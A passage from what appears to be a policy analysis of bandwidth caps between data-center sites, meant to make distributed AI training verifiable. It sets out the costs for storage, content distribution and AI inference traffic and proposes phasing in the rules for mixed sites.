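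| Storage tiering | Nearly everything | At mixed sites, large recalls take a day | One held exchange a day at mixed sites |
| Content distribution | Everything at separated sites. At mixed sites, releases planned a day ahead | At mixed sites, most personalized pages and all but about 500 live broadcasts per link | The same 1 Gbps that replication uses |
| AI inference | Text queries for each group of 100 racks | Most image-heavy failover, moving KV caches, and loading a new model in minutes | 778 full exchanges in 90 days at 1.6 Gbps |

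Most of the remaining synchronization would use the bandwidth left open for live traffic, especially AI queries. The bulk transfers that the scheme exempts add little. Like the tight cap on its own, the scheme would not stop a run compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B. For a provider with ten regions, the limit on each group of accelerators is stricter than the cap, because a site with nine capped links could send 9 Gbps in total.

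That advantage disappears at large sites unless inspectors can stop the groups from combining their updates, perhaps with a random router like Lucid Computing's.

Separating accelerators from ordinary servers would be the largest expense for many providers, but the scheme gives them a strong reason to do it, because a mixed site could still send backups and archives but not most of the web pages it generates for individual users. A drafter could phase in the rules, starting with the hold and the emergency lifting, and apply the tight cap to mixed sites only after providers have had time to move their equipment.
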